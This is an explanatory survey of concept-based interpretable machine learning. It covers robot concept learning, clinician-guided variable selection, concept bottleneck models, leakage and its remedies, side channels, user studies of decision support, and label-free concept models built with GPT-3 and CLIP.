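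The test scenes were half positive and half negative, so guessing would score 50%. With 500 label queries, the bootstrapped PointNets classified at least 80% correctly for most concepts. A baseline PointNet that learned directly from the labelled scenes eventually reached about 70% on the three position concepts but did no better than chance on the other six, even with the actively chosen queries.

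The distance between two objects is easy to estimate from the centres of their point clouds, but whether a mug is upright depends on its shape. A few hundred examples cover too few shapes and camera angles for a network to learn to recognise an upright mug. The 80,000 automatically labelled scenes cover many more.

The small network also had help that the label count leaves out. The experimenters had adjusted the library of 3D models so that all objects had a consistent alignment and scale. This in effect recorded which way up each object goes, so "upright" could be measured as the angle between the object's vertical axis and the world's, whatever the object looked like. This work needs to be done only once for all concepts, but a home with unusual objects would need more of it.

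A robot also has to act on a concept. In another test, the experimenters took 1,000 scenes where the concept was absent and moved one object to the position where the learned concept had its highest value. The bootstrapped concepts produced correct placements more than half the time, while several baseline concepts barely passed 10%. A concept that classifies 80% of scenes correctly can still produce many bad placements. The search may make this worse because it picks the highest value even when that value is wrong. On a real robot arm, the concepts gave good poses for unfamiliar objects, though the moved object sometimes collided with the other one.

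At the expert's speed, 500 labels take 10 minutes. Demonstrations reached the same 80% after about 200 examples, but those would take 20 minutes, so labeling is faster here even though each demonstration is more informative. Randomly flipping 1–10% of the answers did limited damage, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors may not be random. Active learning could make this worse, because confusion queries select borderline scenes, where people are probably least consistent.

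### Marking variables instead of cases

Labelling takes longer when each example is a patient, because a clinician has to read the chart to decide whether the patient has anxiety. But she can see at once that a prescription for lorazepam is related to anxiety. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020), the person therefore marks which input variables belong to a concept instead of labelling cases.

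This only works if the concept's definition is a list of variables. Each variable x counts how often a code or word occurs in a case, and each a is 1 if the variable is on the list and 0 if it isn't:

**concept present if a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≥ 1, otherwise absent**

A concept counts as present if any variable on its list occurs even once. A clinician can read and check the whole definition, but this kind of definition cannot express exceptions or combinations. For example, if lorazepam is on the list for anxiety, a patient who received it for seizures counts as anxious. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome by adding up one weight per concept.

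Lage and Doshi-Velez look for the most accurate predictions possible with definitions that the person accepts. The procedure handles one concept at a time:

1. The person starts each concept off with one variable, such as "generalized anxiety".
2. The algorithm tries adding each variable that it has not yet proposed and measures how accurate the model's predictions would be. It keeps the top 5%, which is about 50 of the 989 variables in their hospital data.
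3. From these it proposes the variable she seems most likely to accept. It favours variables that tend to occur in the same cases as those she has accepted, and avoids ones that resemble her rejections.
4. If she accepts, the variable joins the list and the algorithm refits the regression. If she rejects it, the definition stays as it was.
5. After a fixed number of proposals, the algorithm moves on to the next concept.

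Predictive accuracy affects only which questions she gets, and she can reject any proposal. For example, adding "other insomnia" to the definition of anxiety might improve the predictions, but the result would no longer define anxiety. The algorithm needs to rank variables by both predictive accuracy and similarity because a purely predictive ranking keeps producing variables from other concepts that affect the outcome in the same way. Using similarity alone makes it hard to find a second group of variables that rarely occurs alongside the first, as with type I and type II diabetes.

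### What the simulated feedback showed

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on two prediction problems. The first was to predict whether a restaurant's average Yelp rating was good or bad from the words in its reviews. The second was to predict whether a patient with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of a first antidepressant. They wrote a list of variables for each concept, three for Yelp and four for the hospital data, and a simulated user accepted a proposal if it was on the list. Each concept got ten proposals. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions and of the concepts on new cases.

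| Method | Yelp: predictions | Yelp: concepts | Hospital: predictions | Hospital: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking variables | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| Labelling cases | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Topic model with chosen anchor words | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Sparse logistic regression without concepts | 69.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| Random forest without concepts | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

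For the same number of answers, marking variables gave much more accurate concepts than labelling cases. The advantage would probably be larger for the same amount of time, because marking a variable is quicker than labelling a case. But the true concepts were lists of variables, which is the form the method assumes. A concept that depends on context would have been a harder test.

The errors in the learned concepts should nearly all be omissions. The simulated user accepted only correct variables, so every variable on the learned list was also on the true list. With ten proposals, the learned list could hold at most 11 variables, while the true list for "female" (which the method had to infer from other codes) had about 70.

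Random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no readable concepts, predicted far better on Yelp and somewhat better on the hospital data. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, a shorter paper on a variant of the method, indicates how much of this gap comes from letting the person reject proposals. When the simulated user accepted every proposal, prediction accuracy on Yelp rose from 75.6% to 85.4%, while concept accuracy fell from 80.6% to 75.9%. On the hospital data, prediction accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.8%, and concept accuracy fell from 81.1% to 63.4%.

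The two papers differ on how much effort the method saves over writing the lists by hand. In the shorter one, four or five randomly chosen correct variables per concept predicted about as well as the interactive procedure. In the fuller one, it took around 50 to match the procedure on the hospital task, and randomly chosen variables never matched it on the Yelp task. The papers used different sets of hospital concepts, and the shorter one also learned a minimum count for each concept, so the saving evidently depends on such details.

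The shorter paper also includes an interview with a practising psychiatrist, who used the system to define insomnia, anxiety and overweight. Most decisions were "almost instantaneous", but the psychiatrist found it difficult to judge variables that were related to a concept without clearly belonging to it, such as type II diabetes for overweight. The final definition of overweight contained obesity, high blood fats, a glucose test, two diabetes codes and a diabetes drug. The simulated user's list for the same concept had five codes and included none of the psychiatrist's five additions, so a simulated user would have rejected them all. Each addition makes some sense given the ones before it, but together they describe metabolic disease more than weight. We can't tell from one interview how often this would happen, but accepting variables one by one doesn't guarantee that the whole list still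 matches the concept's name.

### What each method needs

Bootstrapping needs a simulator that can produce realistic sensor data and has the quantities the concept depends on. Position, orientation and size are enough for "upright", but not for whether a cup looks fragile. Marking variables needs inputs that a person can interpret individually, as a clinician can with prescription codes. Nobody can say whether a single point in a point cloud is relevant to "near". The feature queries avoid this problem because the person answers questions about whole groups of inputs in everyday terms.

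The methods also differ in how the person can check the result. She can read a list of variables and delete any entry she regrets. The bootstrapped concept is stored in a PointNet, so she has to judge it by the robot's behaviour, for example by watching where it puts the mug.

### How long real people take

*CIVIL* (2025) gives some support for asking people what matters instead of collecting more examples. Participants had a fixed amount of time to teach a robot arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. Those who also marked the key features got significantly better performance from the robot than those who only gave demonstrations, even though placing the markers took some of that time.

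In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), 12 people taught a robot how context changes the importance of a feature it already had, such as how far to stay from a person when carrying a sharp utensil. For each question, they chose which of two situations respected the feature better. Sessions lasted 70 to 90 minutes and included an introduction, 50 practice questions, 100 questions for each of two features, and an inspection of the results, so each feature took less than 45 minutes. On a scale from 4 to 28, participants rated the untaught feature 12.3 on average, and the taught one 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. About 50 questions per feature would probably have been enough, though the ratings reflect participants' impressions and don't measure accuracy.

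In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 non-programmers spent 15 minutes with each of three ways to build a filter for unwanted comments. Writing a prompt for a language model generally produced better filters sooner. Participants found keyword rules, which resemble marking variables, easiest for blocking a specific topic, and labelling examples easiest when they could sense what they disliked but couldn't define it. So the easiest kind of input seems to depend on how clearly the person can state the concept.

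Many people can't state their concept clearly at the start. In *Agile Modeling* (2023), 14 users each built an image classifier for a subjective concept in under 30 minutes. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) allowed about 45 minutes per concept and used part of it to help people work out what they meant. Its system showed nine participants borderline images, such as a salad with a creamy dressing for "healthy food", and revised a written definition after each round of answers. A vision-language model then used the definition to classify images.

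The researchers compared the results with each participant's own labels for 200 new images, using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the right images and includes few wrong ones. Averaged over four or five people, the score rose from 0.48 with the initial description to 0.58 for "healthy food", and from 0.48 to 0.59 for a type of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards. Many errors remained after 45 minutes of work.

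As in the feature-trace studies, Merker and colleagues avoided this part of the effort by giving participants all four objectives in advance and reminding them before each condition. *Agile Deliberation* could not ask anyone to define the same concept with a second system, because participants had already settled its boundary after one session.

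## Concept bottleneck models: training a labelled set of concepts together

The methods described so far learn one concept at a time. A *concept bottleneck model* learns a list of named concepts in a single training run, from examples that people have labelled for every concept on the list. It then computes its answer from the predicted concepts alone. Researchers had built such models by 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using the image networks of the time.

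"Concept Bottleneck Models" gives the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. She might want to know whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. She can't find out from an ordinary network, because no single part of it stands for bone spurs. In a bottleneck model, she can replace the value for bone spurs and let the model recompute the grade. Replacing a value this way is called an *intervention*. It changes only the value inside the model, so it doesn't show whether removing the spur would help the patient.

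### Two stages and three ways to train them

The concept stage, g, turns an input x into one number per concept. The answer stage, f, turns those numbers into an answer:

**predicted concepts = g(x), answer = f(predicted concepts)**

An engineer can convert almost any network into this form by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and penalising each unit for differing from its label. The model needs concept labels only during training. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages:

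- *Independent training* fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, separately. The answer stage receives predicted concepts only once the model is in use.
- *Sequential training* fits g first and then fits f to the predictions of g, so f can adapt to the errors that g tends to make.
- *Joint training* fits both stages at once by minimising a weighted sum.

**joint loss = answer loss + λ × sum of the concept losses**

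Here λ sets the weight of a concept error relative to an error in the answer. As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into end-to-end learning, and as λ grows very large it approaches sequential training. Independent and sequential training learn the representation before the task, so the answer influences what the concept units learn only in joint training.

### Knees and birds in 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the three regimes on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, and the model had to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists use the task's ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to assign the grade. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

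The table gives errors on new cases. The knee errors are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical distance from the true value. The end-to-end network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes, which are simple functions trained afterwards to predict the concepts from its activations.

| Training | Knees: grade | Knees: concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
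|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the end-to-end network. On the bird data, independent and sequential training raised the error by more than six percentage points. Joint training avoided most of that increase and had the lowest concept error, so by these figures it was the best way to train a bottleneck model for birds.

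Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the good result on knees. They analysed a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the concepts contain everything the answer depends on. For a large number of training examples, they derived a limit on the excess error, the part of the error that more data would remove:

**excess error with concepts / excess error without ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)**

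In this formula, k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² measure the noise in the answer and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the limit is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the limit rises to about 0.5. Concepts therefore help most when there are few of them and people can label them more reliably than the answer.

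The bottleneck also gave limited protection against spurious correlations. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and swapped the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues would not expect the same protection from an arbitrary list of concepts.

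All these labels take a lot of work. The bird data have 112 concepts per photograph, which adds up to about 1.3 million individual judgements. These were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow in the data was given that label. The extra effort may be smaller for X-rays, since a doctor already reading an image can note a few findings.

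### Correcting the concepts

To simulate an expert who corrects the model, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true labels. In the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, the error also fell substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts, where a group might be all the possible wing colours.

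These results are an optimistic estimate of how well people would do, because the simulated expert never made a mistake. The estimate is especially optimistic for the bird task, because all birds of a species had the same labels, so a full set of corrected values nearly identifies the species.

The independently trained model responded best to corrections on both tasks, although its grades on the knee task were slightly worse than the other models' without corrections. Its answer stage had learned from true concept values, which are also what an intervention supplies. The other models' answer stages had learned from predicted values, which have a different distribution.

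When the researchers trained a joint model on the knees with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values made the grades slightly worse, which suggested a deeper problem. For the main experiments, they had chosen the λ that gave the most accurate answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same values, with the caveat that the results depend heavily on this choice.

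### How a correct concept can reveal the answer

A small invented example shows how true information can make a model worse. A model has to predict from an X-ray whether a patient will need an operation, and its only concept is "bone spur". Half of the patients need the operation, and spurs are equally common among those who do and those who don't. Knowing about the spur is therefore no help at all. Joint training might nevertheless produce these values:

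| Bone spur | Operation needed | Model's value for "bone spur" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| Present | No | 0.8 | 1 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| Absent | No | 0.2 | 0 |

The rounded value is right for every patient, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. The answer stage can also be right every time by predicting an operation whenever the value is within 0.15 of either 0 or 1. A radiologist looking at the display sees a correctly recognised bone spur and a correct prediction, and will naturally assume that the spur explains the prediction.

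Now she corrects the value to exactly 1 where there is a spur and exactly 0 where there is none. Both values are within 0.15 of an end of the scale, so the model predicts an operation for everybody. Her corrections are all accurate, but they reduce the model's accuracy to chance, or 50%. No other answer stage could do better with these inputs, because the true concept contains no information about the operation.

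The extra information in the predicted value is called *leakage*. More precisely, leakage is the information about the answer that remains in the predicted value once the true concept is known:

**leakage = I(predicted value; answer | true concept)**

The letter I stands for *mutual information*, the average amount that can be learned about one quantity from another, and the part after the bar is what one already knows. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. The leakage in the example is the full bit, whereas a model that output 0.9 for every spur and 0.1 otherwise would have no leakage.

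Training produces such values because they lower the joint loss. Suppose the model output 0.99 for every spur and 0.01 otherwise. With the usual logarithmic loss, its concept loss would be 0.010 per patient, but its answer loss could not fall below 0.693, the loss from guessing. The leaky model in the table has an average concept loss of 0.164, but its answer loss can approach zero, so it can reach a lower joint loss unless λ is above about 4.5.

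A larger λ doesn't rule out leakage, because the model can leak through smaller differences in its outputs. If it outputs 0.99 for a spur with an operation and 0.98 for a spur without one (and 0.01 and 0.02 when there is no spur), the extra concept loss is only 0.005, and λ would have to exceed about 137 for the leak to increase the total loss. Many models pass the answer stage *logits*, which put probabilities on an unbounded scale where 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.98 becomes 3.9, so the answer stage can easily tell the two apart.

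### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found the same pattern in trained models. They compared pairs of models that were about equally accurate but responded differently to interventions. In the most striking pair, trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both models had an accuracy of 1.000 for both the concepts and the answer, but λ was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other.

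The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. The model with the larger λ did as well as an answer stage trained on true concepts, but the model with the smaller λ scored 67 percentage points lower than that answer stage. Its predicted concepts were already correct after rounding, so it must have depended on their exact values, as in the bone spur example. This dependence was not visible in either concept accuracy or answer accuracy.

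To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues subtract what the true concept reveals about the answer from what the predicted value reveals:

**leakage score = (I(predicted value; answer) − I(true concept; answer)) / H(answer)**

H(answer) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so dividing by it puts the score on a scale up to 1. The bone spur model scores (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. Negative differences are set to zero on the grounds that they indicate a badly learned concept. But a model can learn a concept badly and leak at the same time. By the rules of mutual information, the difference equals the leakage as defined above minus the information about the answer that the true concept would still add to the predicted value. If these two amounts are equal, the score is zero even when the concept leaks.

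The score is still useful in practice, because it correlates with the accuracy lost under intervention. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight experimental settings, including birds and skin lesions. Parisini and colleagues also measured leakage between concepts, such as when the value for beak shape reveals something about wing colour. This usually mattered less than leakage about the answer. In their experiments, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off before reaching zero, and with λ above about 10 the models often failed to learn the task properly.

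Leakage can also occur because the listed concepts omit something the task depends on, and no setting of λ can remove this cause. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the input contains any hint of spread, training will tend to store that hint in the values of the listed concepts. A clinician who then corrects the grade also overwrites the information about spread, so the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

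Sequential training removes the incentive for leakage, since the concept stage never receives the answers, but it doesn't prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits to learn two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then showed it only other digits. A classifier could tell even digits from odd ones significantly better than chance from the model's values for the two concepts. Neither a 6 nor a 7 is a 4 or a 5, but they differ from those digits in slightly different ways, and the values reflect this.

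### Rounding, penalties and rejection

The simplest fix is to round the concept predictions. A *hard* concept bottleneck model trains its answer stage on true concepts, then passes it only 0s and 1s. In the bone spur example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, and the leak disappears. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for hard models on every dataset they tried. A hard model's mistakes can still be related to the answer, for instance if one class has blurrier images. But the answer stage cannot have learned to use those mistakes, because it never saw them in training.

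Rounding also shows how little the concepts contributed. A hard model would predict operations at chance from the beginning, so the radiologist's corrections could not lower its accuracy. Rounding discards uncertainty too, since the answer stage receives the same value for a faint shadow scored 0.55 as for an unmistakable spur.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the continuous values and penalise the extra information. They point out that the usual loss requires each value to contain its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. In principle, a single value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. Their *minimal* concept bottleneck model adds a third term for each concept:

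**penalty = γ × ½ (value − target)²**

The target for a yes-or-no concept is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The values here are logits, so the 0.9 and 0.8 in the bone spur example become 2.2 and 1.4. Their penalties are 0.32 and 1.30 before multiplication by γ, and the total penalty is zero only if both values equal 3.

During training, the method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value, which makes small differences much less useful. An answer stage that had to distinguish 4.6 from 3.9 through this noise would be right only about 64% of the time. Small leaks could still add up across many concepts, and setting γ too low will leave some of them in place.

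The penalty also makes it clearer what value to give a concept during an intervention. In a model that uses logits, a concept that is certainly present would need an infinite value. Koh and colleagues worked around this on the birds by setting a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data if it was present, or to the 5th percentile if it was absent. In the bone spur example, those percentiles would correspond to 0.9 and 0.1, the two values that signal an operation. In a minimal model, the corrected value is +3 or −3, where training has already placed the concept. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are more interpretable and respond better to interventions than the alternatives they tested.

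In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) propose a different remedy for the digits. They argue that the leak comes from using a model on inputs unlike those it learned from, and that more labels for 4s and 5s would make the leak worse. Their network learns labelled concepts alongside some unlabelled dimensions used only to reconstruct the image, a design they borrow from work on disentangled representations. It also learns a typical position for each class.

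At test time, the network rejects an image if its concept values are too far from every class or if the reconstruction is too poor. A network trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because the 3's concept values are far from both classes, and an 8 because it can't reconstruct the 8 well. Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds so that 95% of the training images pass.

They report that this prevents leakage with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary bottleneck models. Rejection would not help the radiologist, however, because all her patients resemble those in the training data and there would be no reason to reject any of them. It protects against leaks on unfamiliar inputs, while rounding and the information penalty also protect against leaks on familiar ones.

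None of these repairs ensures that a concept comes from the right part of the image. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a hummingbird that showed certain concepts. The model's values for several of those concepts went up instead of down, and its predictions for two of the four concepts shown became wrong, yet it still named the species correctly. A hard model could make the same kind of mistake, because rounding a value doesn't change where it came from.

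Huang and colleagues add a training term that encourages the network's internal filters to form separate, coherent groups, though this doesn't guarantee that a group responds to the intended part of the image. With only 10% of the concept labels, their model kept about 93% of the answer accuracy it had with all of them, which would greatly reduce the human effort needed. But a model can keep its answers accurate by leaking, so this result doesn't show that the concepts were preserved equally well. Their main comparison also uses only one training run per model.

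### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Removing leakage makes a model less accurate if its concepts leave out something the answer depends on. For example, nobody can reliably identify reptiles from a list of concepts that omits scales. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and people can't foresee every concept a task will need. A language model can produce a longer list more cheaply, but he notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than end-to-end networks.

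The usual way to supply the missing information is a *side channel*, a set of additional values that go from the input to the answer stage without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already suggested this in 2020 and noted its drawback. If the side channel also contains information about bone spurs, correcting the spur concept no longer changes everything the model has inferred about spurs. In the extreme case, the side channel contains the answer and the concepts have no effect on the model's output.

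Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They let it answer each case twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something unrelated to the input:

**independence score = share of cases in which both answers agree**

A score of 100% means that the side channel never changes the answer. With 1,000 test cases, the measured score will be within about 4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. How good a score is depends on the number of possible answers. If the bone spur model had a side channel that contained the answer, its predictions without the channel would be guesses, and these would still match its normal predictions about half the time. A score of 50% would therefore mean that the model depends completely on the channel,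 whereas for a model that chooses among 200 species, it would mean that the concepts matter a good deal.

Debot and Marra found that leading side-channel models depend heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two answers made the models substantially more interpretable and more responsive to interventions. Designers can thus choose how much accuracy to aim for and see how much interpretability they give up for it.

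They also find that a very simple answer stage, though easier to read, can make the model rely more on its side channel, whose values nobody can read. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer completely, but a weighted sum can't express this rule, so a model with a linear answer stage will still need its side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues for accepting the drawback. He trained models on the bird data with only 22 concepts. An independent model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A model with a side channel of 500 unlabelled values reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as accurately. Correcting its concepts improved it further, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

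The side channel didn't do this without help. With ordinary joint training, the same kind of model hardly responded to interventions, and neither did some other leaky models. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a further term to the loss:

**added loss = answer loss after setting every listed concept to its true value**

This trains the answer stage on corrected concepts, as independent training does, but keeps the side channel. The model can then learn to use the concept values where they are informative and the side channel for the rest. For one type of model, the extra term increased training time by only 10%.

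He calls leakage *benign* if it adds information that the concepts lack and is kept separate from the values that an intervention replaces. The leakage in the bone spur example is not benign, because the clue about the operation is in the number that the radiologist overwrites. If the clue were in a side channel, she could set the spur to 1 or 0 without destroying the clue, and the prediction would stay the same, as it should for an irrelevant concept.

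It is harder to say whether such a model is still interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga looked at the five largest weights in the answer stage for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same as in the independent model, almost as many as two independent models share with each other (4.5). Without the added loss, the figure was 2.0. This suggests that the model uses its concepts in much the same way as the independent model, but 500 small weights can together affect the answer more than five large ones. The model also gets right at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent model gets wrong, presumably largely because of values without names.

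He replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain the answer in any model, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. This argument is persuasive where people mainly want the right species, but less so for the cancer clinician, who may prefer a model that visibly lacks information about whether the tumour has spread, rather than one that uses that information without displaying it.

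He also sets aside the worry about spurious correlations because it applies to all neural networks. It does, but the original bottleneck helped models resist misleading backgrounds, and a side channel can let them rely on those backgrounds again. Joint training and side channels seem worthwhile when the concept list has known gaps, accuracy matters more than a complete explanation, and someone has tested how the model responds to interventions. Where a person must be able to approve each reason for a decision, it would be safer to extend the list and accept lower accuracy until the list is good enough.

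### Do these models help people decide?

In the experiments above, corrections came from the dataset. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when real people use the models. Earlier studies of this kind had only 13 to 15 people per condition. This one had 705 participants after exclusions, of whom 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 told apart two species of sparrow.

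The tasks were deliberately different: most people know what an email looks like, but concepts such as "operational tone" leave room for opinion, whereas few people know these sparrows but anyone can check a photograph for a "striped chest". Each model had six concepts, to keep the display manageable. The models used independent training, so their answer stages could not have learned to exploit leaks.

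Every participant classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was wrong on two of the ten. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label, the label with the detected concepts, or the label with concepts that participants could switch on and off to see how the prediction changed. The table shows how often participants were right.

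| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. For the sparrows, only participants who saw concepts did significantly better than those without support, but their advantage over those who saw just the label was not significant. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 80% on either task, so even the best groups were only slightly more accurate than the model alone.

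Some evidence suggests that concepts help people notice the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, participants who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time (p = 0.047). For the sparrows, though, the significant gains were on items the model got right, where accuracy rose from 74% without support to about 90% with concepts.

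Real users corrected far fewer concepts than the simulated expert of 2020. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts in the sparrow task and 22% in the email task. They also changed 5% of the concepts that matched the dataset's labels in the sparrow task and 9% in the email task. About a third of the participants who could adjust concepts never did.

With the sparrows, people were right on 88% of the items where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. With the emails, changing a concept made no significant difference to accuracy. People can check whether a bird has a stripe by looking at it, but when they disagree with the model about an email's tone, they may be no more reliable than the model.

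When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never interacted with the concepts, accuracy in the adjustable sparrow condition rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that interaction adds something beyond a plain label, but it is fairly weak. People who choose to interact may simply be more careful, and the label-only group still included its less careful members. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email task, so care can't be the whole explanation. But care could matter more in an unfamiliar task, where looking closely at the bird helps.

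The sparrow study also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group without support. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. The results were the same for those 400 alone, but the people who remained in the unsupported group may still have been unusually attentive. If so, the study would understate the benefit of support.

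Seeing the concepts didn't significantly change people's overall trust in the model. But in both tasks, participants who had actively changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system would outperform a human novice. The model was wrong on a fifth of the items, so a little less trust may have been appropriate. The study covers only choices between two classes. A model for all 200 bird species would need many more concepts, and its users would have to find the wrong ones among them.

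## Letting language models propose and label the concepts

The bird dataset needed about 1.3 million human judgements for its 112 concepts, and most tasks have no such dataset. A designer can avoid nearly all of this work by having a language model write the list of concepts and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, label the images. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write factual sentences about each class and used those sentences as the concepts. With one training image per class, their models were 11.7% more accurate than a simple classifier without concepts.

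### From class names to an answer

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this idea into a procedure that works with almost any image network. It needs no concept labels, but the training images still need class labels. The procedure uses CLIP, a 2021 model that turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space.

1. GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
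2. Filters delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or to each other, and phrases that match none of the training images well according to CLIP.
3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase.
4. A new layer on top of the image network learns one unit per phrase. Each unit's values should rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its phrase, and a last filter removes the units that follow them poorly.
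5. A final layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of the units. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which leaves 25 to 35 phrases per class.

The score in the third step is the dot product of the two vectors:

**score = image vector · phrase vector**

The fourth step compares a unit with CLIP by rescaling both sets of values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubing them, and measuring how closely they match. Cubing gives images with extreme values much more influence, since a value of 2 becomes 8 while a value of 0.5 becomes 0.125. Training therefore puts most weight on the images that match a phrase best and little on borderline cases. It also never sets a threshold above which the concept counts as present.

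For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, GPT-3 produced 177 phrases and the filters kept 142. They removed "a cat" because it would have given away the answer, and "4 wheels" because "four wheels" was already on the list. They also removed two phrases that a person would probably have kept, "legs" because CLIP did not detect it strongly enough and "a wheel" because its unit did not follow it closely enough.

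The resulting models were nearly as accurate as the networks they came from. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a model with 4,505 concepts got 72.0% of the images right, compared with 76.1% for the original network and 74.4% for that network with an equally sparse final layer. On the bird images, the figures were 74.3%, 76.7% and 76.0%, respectively. Training took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor.

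A person can also correct the final layer by hand. When the ImageNet model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, Oikarinen and colleagues increased the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and reduced it for crickets. Five such edits changed 10 of the model's 34,550 non-zero weights. On other images, they corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. The person has to know which concept distinguishes the two classes, and the edit helps only if the unit for "a green color" actually detects green.

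The explanations also depend on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concepts again, the accuracy hardly changed (71.9%), but the new model sometimes explained the same image with quite different concepts. All of them seemed relevant, so a user who saw only one explanation would have no reason to suspect that another run might produce a different one.

### Whether the scores match what is in the image

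To test whether the names fit the units, Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers the ten images that activated each unit most and asked whether the unit's name described them. Three workers rated each of the 4,505 units. They agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the original network's units, which another method had named after training. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from. They were stricter than the workers but also preferred the label-free model.

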